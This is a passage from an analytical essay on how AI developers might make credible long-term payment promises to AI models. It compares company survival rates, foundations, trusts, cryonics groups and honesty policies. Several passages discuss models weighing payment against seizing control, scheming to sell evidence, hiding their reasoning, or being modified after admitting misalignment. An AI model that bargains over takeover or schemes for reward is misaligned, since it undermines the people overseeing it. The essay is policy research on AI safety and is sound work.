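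These rates are too low because they leave out nationalised companies that later returned to private ownership or ended in another way. According to Hannah, every French, Russian and Mexican company on the list came under state ownership at some stage, as did many of the German ones. Saint-Gobain, for example, counts as a survivor because it was private again by 1995. The rates also miss partial seizures. Rio Tinto counts as a survivor even though Spain nationalised its core assets, and German companies lost subsidiaries abroad in both world wars. Hannah observes that governments were more likely to take over large companies than small ones. A leading AI developer's size protects it from buyers, but it could therefore attract a government, which can take over a company without outbidding anyone.

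### The payment a model would need

A risk-neutral recipient values every extra dollar equally, so a payment made with probability P must be 1/P times as large as a guaranteed one to be worth the same. The table shows how much a typical listed company would have to offer to match a guaranteed $100 paid on the same date.

| Chance that a new chief executive keeps the promise (qc) | Due in ten years | Due in thirty years |
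|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $136 | $253 |
| 0.7 | $177 | $553 |
| 0.5 | $229 | $1,206 |

A model that gives equal weight to 0.9 and 0.5 should average the two resulting probabilities of payment, then calculate the fair offer from that average. For a payment due in thirty years, the average is 24% and the fair offer is $419. Averaging the two offers in the table instead would give $730, which is far too much.

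Most models might not value money in this way. Redwood Research is most optimistic about deals with models that gain less and less from each extra dollar, because a modest sum would satisfy them. But the same trait makes it harder to offset uncertainty with a larger offer. If four times as much money is worth only twice as much to the model, the multiplier becomes 1/P², and the middle offer for thirty years rises from $553 to $3,057.

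Even so, accepting an unlikely payment can be better for a model than trying to take control. Redwood Research is considering models with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. If trying would forfeit the payment, such a model with an 18% chance of being paid should accept any payment worth more than about 5.5% of what control would be worth to it. That would be an enormous sum for a model that always wants more, but perhaps a small one for a model whose wants are easily met.

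Models may not believe an implausibly large offer, and a bigger debt also gives each new chief executive more reason to abandon it. If raising the payment from $100 to $553 lowers qc from 0.7 to 0.5, the required payment rises to $1,206, and offering that much may lower qc again. Unless a contract protects the payment, a company may be unable to make up for weak credibility by offering more money.

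## Choosing a longer-lived promisor or a shorter promise

A developer can make a promise safer by handing it to an organisation with a lower yearly rate of loss, h, or by fulfilling it sooner.

### Companies owned by foundations

Some companies belong to an industrial foundation, a non-profit institution whose main purpose is to keep a particular business going. Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland are examples, but the arrangement is most common in Denmark. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), such a foundation has no owners or members, and its founder can't reverse the decision to set it up. Nobody, including the founder's heirs, can sell the foundation.

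*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies and 10% of the others last beyond forty years, counting either a merger or a closure as the end of a company.

Part of this gap arises because founders typically give a company to a foundation about thirty years after starting it, so companies that failed earlier could never join the foundation-owned group. Thomsen and colleagues point this out and look separately at companies that had reached thirty. By age sixty, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. These figures imply annual disappearance rates of about 1.2% and 5.4%.

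Even these rates may exaggerate the advantage of foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues also report that 1.5% of foundation-owned companies and 2.8% of the others closed or merged. If these are yearly rates, as the averages for their sample suggest, foundation-owned companies disappear about half as often as others, whereas the survival curves suggest they disappear less than a quarter as often.

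Foundation-owned companies had 36% lower odds of closing or merging, after adjusting for size, profitability and industry. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the odds were 58% lower. But the odds did not differ significantly between foundation-owned companies and those in which a family held at least 5% of the shares, so a committed owner may matter more than a foundation. Founders may also choose foundations for companies they already expect to last. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the research.

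A company with a stable owner can still lose its managers. Foundation-owned companies lost slightly fewer senior managers each year than similar companies, but the difference disappeared after an unprofitable year. A promise that depends on particular managers is therefore still at risk when money is short.

### Charities, universities and public bodies

Records of other long-lived institutions mostly leave out the failures, as lists of famous old companies do. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that had existed in recognisable form since 1520, and 70 of them were universities.

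The historian Donald Tewksbury found that of 516 colleges founded in sixteen American states before the Civil War, only 104, or about 20%, still existed in the late 1920s. Later historians objected that some of the 516 had obtained a charter but never taught a student, so the survival rate of working colleges was higher.

Some charitable gifts have lasted for centuries. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen, with the final payout due after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. The money lasted, but demand for the loans dwindled and the funds' managers found other uses for it.

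A Dutch public body has kept a promise for even longer. In 1648 the water board Lekdijk Bovendams, which looked after a dike on the river Lek, issued a bond for 1,000 guilders that promised interest forever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003, and in 2015 the board's legal successor paid Yale €136.20 in back interest, according to *Yale's Dutch water bond* (2015). Yale Alumni Magazine dates the board to 1323. The board no longer exists, but the dike still needs maintenance, which gave the authorities a reason to pass the board's work and debts to a successor.

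The bond now pays only about €11 a year, because the board cut the interest rate from 5% to 2.5% and the original sum was never adjusted for inflation. A model that accepted a fixed payment on similar terms could receive every instalment and still get little of value.

Yale's bond is one of five known to exist, according to *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*, and Xataka On's *400 Years Ago, a Dutch Company Issued a Bond* reports that wars, floods and fires destroyed many others. Their loss isn't evidence that the board refused to pay, since an owner without the document may never have asked. 24oranges' *Dutch centuries-old bond keeps paying interest* reports that somebody must collect the interest at least once a generation. A model in storage would need a person or an organisation to claim its payment.

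### The early cryonics organisations

Cryonics organisations freeze people who have died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Like a model in storage, a frozen person can't complain, sue or move to another provider. Perry (1992, later updated) found that all but one of the 17 documented freezings up to 1973 ended in failure.

Money was usually part of the problem. Most of the organisations relied on relatives to pay for storage, and many relatives stopped paying. One man's storage ended when his son moved to Australia and no longer wanted the expense. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, said he had maintained a capsule containing four bodies for a year and a half after the relatives stopped paying. Perry concludes that he then let the bodies thaw. In all, nine bodies thawed in Nelson's underground vault at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles.

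The relatives eventually sued, too late to help anyone in the vault, and the court awarded them nearly $1 million. It found that Nelson had committed fraud and that he and a mortician who had helped him had intentionally caused emotional distress. The mortician's insurer paid the relatives $400,000. Nelson paid his lawyers but none of the award.

Devoted carers could fail as well. Nicholas DeBlasio tended his wife's capsule himself in New Jersey, checking it every seven weeks, by which time the liquid nitrogen had nearly run out. He ended the attempt in 1980 after repeated equipment failures. In the one early success, James Bedford's son kept him frozen at a series of sites for about two decades before transferring him to the Alcor Life Extension Foundation. Inside Science reports that an examination in 1991 found no obvious deterioration.

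Perry argues that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after those already frozen, because they have a personal stake in doing it well. He also says that failures have become rare. He works for Alcor, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but his account of the early failures includes names and dates that others can check.

Stored weights are cheaper to maintain than frozen bodies and don't need liquid nitrogen. But someone still has to pay for storage, check the files and copy them to new equipment. If a developer sets aside enough money for this at the start, keeping the promise no longer depends on someone agreeing to pay each year.

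### Control structures at AI developers

At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body that has no ordinary shareholders has power over the board. Founders at several developers hold shares with extra votes. These structures slow some changes of control, but none has a long record.

| Structure | What it slows | Who can change it | Tests up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A takeover or a change of mission that its directors oppose | The trustees and the company; under the 2023 terms, also a large supermajority of shareholders | No public dispute with management |
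| OpenAI Foundation | A takeover, or an attempt by investors to replace the board | The foundation's directors, within conditions agreed with two state attorneys general | No public dispute since the 2025 reorganisation; its directors lost one in 2023 |
| Founder voting shares | A hostile takeover, or dismissal by outside shareholders | Usually the founders, through their votes | At Meta, repeated shareholder proposals for equal votes have failed; Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026 |

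A buyer of Anthropic would need to win over both the founders, who could use their narrow majority of the votes to block a sale, and the directors the trust elects, who could refuse to recommend one. The founders would probably lose that majority if any one of them stopped voting with the rest.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. It also said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, the founders can block such a change but could also supply most of the votes for one.

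The trustees have changed quickly. Two of the original five left within eight months of the announcement, because of their other work. The trust chose its first director in 2024. Its existence was not enough to preserve Anthropic's commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation held only about 26% of the company's shares after the 2025 reorganisation, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so investors can't replace the board by outvoting the foundation. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes the foundation a weak check on the company. The foundation's directors also need the staff's support, which the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lacked.

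Founder shares protect a promise only while the founders still support it, and the protection can end when a founder sells or dies.

All three structures do more to prevent takeovers than to keep a particular promise. If a typical listed company faced no takeovers, the middle estimate for a ten-year promise would rise only from 57% to 64%, because new chief executives would still account for most of the losses. A structure that required every new chief executive to keep the promise would help more, but none of these three is known to do that for promises to models.

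### A foundation that represents the model

Redwood Research proposes a more direct arrangement, in which a developer would donate money to an independent foundation and earmark it for a particular model. Trustees would represent that model's interests and decide with it how to spend the money, as long as the spending was legal and did not endanger humanity. The model could spend the money on computing time to reflect on its values, give it to a cause or leave it invested.

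The foundation would hold most of the money in escrow until payment was due, so that money would not be lost if the developer failed or changed hands. The model would still depend on the trustees to judge its conduct fairly and release the payment, perhaps decades later.

Redwood Research accepts that binding the trustees may be hard, because the law wasn't designed for trusts whose beneficiaries are AI systems. It therefore relies heavily on choosing trustees who care about the job. That may work for the first trustees, but they will eventually choose successors whom neither the developer nor the model has met.

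Older trusts show how trustees can drift from a founder's wishes. In 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey, the chocolate company, tried to sell it. They gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale and local people protested. The art collector Albert Barnes left instructions that his paintings should stay where he had hung them, but in 2004 a judge allowed his foundation's trustees to move the collection to Philadelphia.

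A trust for a model would need someone to enforce it, as the attorney general does for charitable trusts. Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, which allows certain trusts without a human beneficiary or a charitable purpose and lets a named person enforce them. The standard version limits enforcement to 21 years, which is too short for a thirty-year promise, but some states, including Delaware, have no such limit. A charitable foundation could last longer, but it would have to serve a charitable purpose, which might not be what the model wants.

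Giving the money directly to the model would remove the need for trustees, but a developer that opened a bank account and gave the model the password could still change the password, retrain the model or stop running it. Courts would not treat the model as the owner. Peter Salib, a law professor, wants the law to let AI systems own property and make contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the danger that misaligned AI systems and humans will end up in violent conflict. Salib thinks peaceful bargaining gives such systems an alternative to seizing power.

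Legal rights would make payment safer, but a later government could take them away. People defend one another's property partly because they fear theirs could be taken next, and they may not feel that fear when a government takes money from an AI system. A thirty-year promise backed by new property rights therefore depends on both the promisor and those rights surviving.

### Published honesty policies

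A model also needs to know whether an offer is real. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model might reasonably suspect that a promised payment is part of another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies:

- Developers would not deceive models about deals or present them with fake versions of important offers.
- They would always tell the truth in any conversation that contains a special piece of text, which they would keep outside users from entering.
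- They would compensate models for harm they suffered by helping humans, especially if humans had deceived them.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. A pair of tags would mark statements that the company promises are true. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would log each use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. False statements could still appear between the tags in two cases, in text used for early training and in tests on some models that the company had trained not to rely on the tags.

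The draft is less firm about payment. It states an intention to compensate models but makes no binding commitment, because the details still need work. But it includes steps that would make later compensation possible, such as keeping the weights of every deployed model and the prompts used to deceive models in experiments.

These measures mainly address whether a model can believe an offer today, and they don't ensure that a new chief executive will pay in ten years. Successors can also rewrite an honesty policy. Forethought leaves the procedure for changing it blank, though it recommends that any real policy include one. A company could follow the tagging rules, announce that it had withdrawn its promise, and remain honest.

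But a false offer could do lasting damage. If later models learned that a developer had broken its honesty policy, they would have reason to distrust other developers' offers too. The policy is therefore most useful when a developer can prove quickly that it keeps its word.

### Paying promptly

Instead of finding a promisor that lasts, a developer could make payment prompt, easy to verify and impossible to reverse. For example, it could donate to a charity of the model's choice on the day it receives useful evidence, or give the model computing time to use as it likes. The model would not have to trust a future chief executive, and because it would not need to own anything for long, nobody could take the payment back later.

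Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried something like this with Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. The donation shows that people can keep a short promise to a model. But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, so the experiment doesn't show that payment motivated it.

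Prompt payment is better suited to cooperation that can be checked quickly. If a model reveals a security hole or demonstrates that it can hide its reasoning, engineers can check the claim at once. They may need years to find out whether it did its best on safety research, and longer to find out whether it has given up trying to seize power. Paying in full before those checks would weaken the model's reason to cooperate. A developer could pay part at once and hold back the rest, but the withheld part would carry all the risks of a long promise.

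The model also has to be able to verify the payment. A donation receipt is weak evidence if the developer controls everything the model reads. An honesty policy could help, as could letting the model search for independent confirmation. Redwood Research also supports immediate payments as a way to build a record that later models can examine.

Some models may want something that prompt payment can't provide. A model that cares about animal welfare might be content with a donation today, but one that wants to influence the distant future, or to run again once society is stable, might prefer a larger payment later. If a model doesn't mind waiting, Redwood Research expects it to prefer money held in escrow. Giving such a model a lot of computing power now could also be dangerous, because the model might use it to gain control.

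Payment can create bad incentives whatever its timing. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 offer for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which a model might take as a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib adds that a model that admits to being misaligned gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. The payment would have to compensate the model for that loss as well as pay for the information.

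### Three promises compared

The starting point is the earlier middle estimate for a typical listed company, a loss of 5.7% a year.

A trust needs different inputs. No survival rate exists for trusts set up for AI models, so the example borrows the 1.2% a year at which foundation-owned companies disappeared after age thirty. A buyer can't acquire the trust, so the acquisition rate is zero. Suppose the leading trustee changes as often as a chief executive, 13% a year, and that each successor has a 95% chance of keeping a promise that is legally binding. Then

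h = 0.012 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0185

or about 1.9% a year.

| Promise | Yearly rate of loss | Chance of a committed promisor when it falls due | Offer worth $100 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, by a listed company | 5.7% | 94% | $106 |
| Ten years, by a listed company | 5.7% | 57% | $177 |
| Ten years, by a trust with legally bound trustees | 1.9% | 83% | $120 |
| Ten years, by a trust whose trustees can change course freely | 5.1% | 60% | $167 |

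In the last row, each new trustee has a 70% chance of keeping the promise, the same as a new chief executive in the company example. The trust is then hardly safer than the company. The trust's advantage therefore comes mostly from binding the trustees, which Redwood Research considers difficult, and much less from its longevity.

The one-year promise is safer than any of the ten-year promises, even though an ordinary company makes it. Its figure also falls less if the promises are unenforceable policies that may lapse while the same people are in charge. Adding the lapse rate given earlier, 2% to 4% a year, lowers the one-year figure to 91–93% and the company's ten-year figure to 38–46%.

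A developer could make ten one-year promises in a row instead of one ten-year promise. The chance that it keeps all ten is no higher, at 57%, but the model can stop cooperating after the first broken promise and lose only one year's payment. This works only while the model is in use and still has something to offer.

The trust's 83% chance of success also depends on the trust receiving the money on the first day. If the company promises to fund the trust after two years, the promise is subject to the company's risk for two years and the trust's for eight. The chance of success falls to 77%, and the company could raise it by transferring the money sooner.
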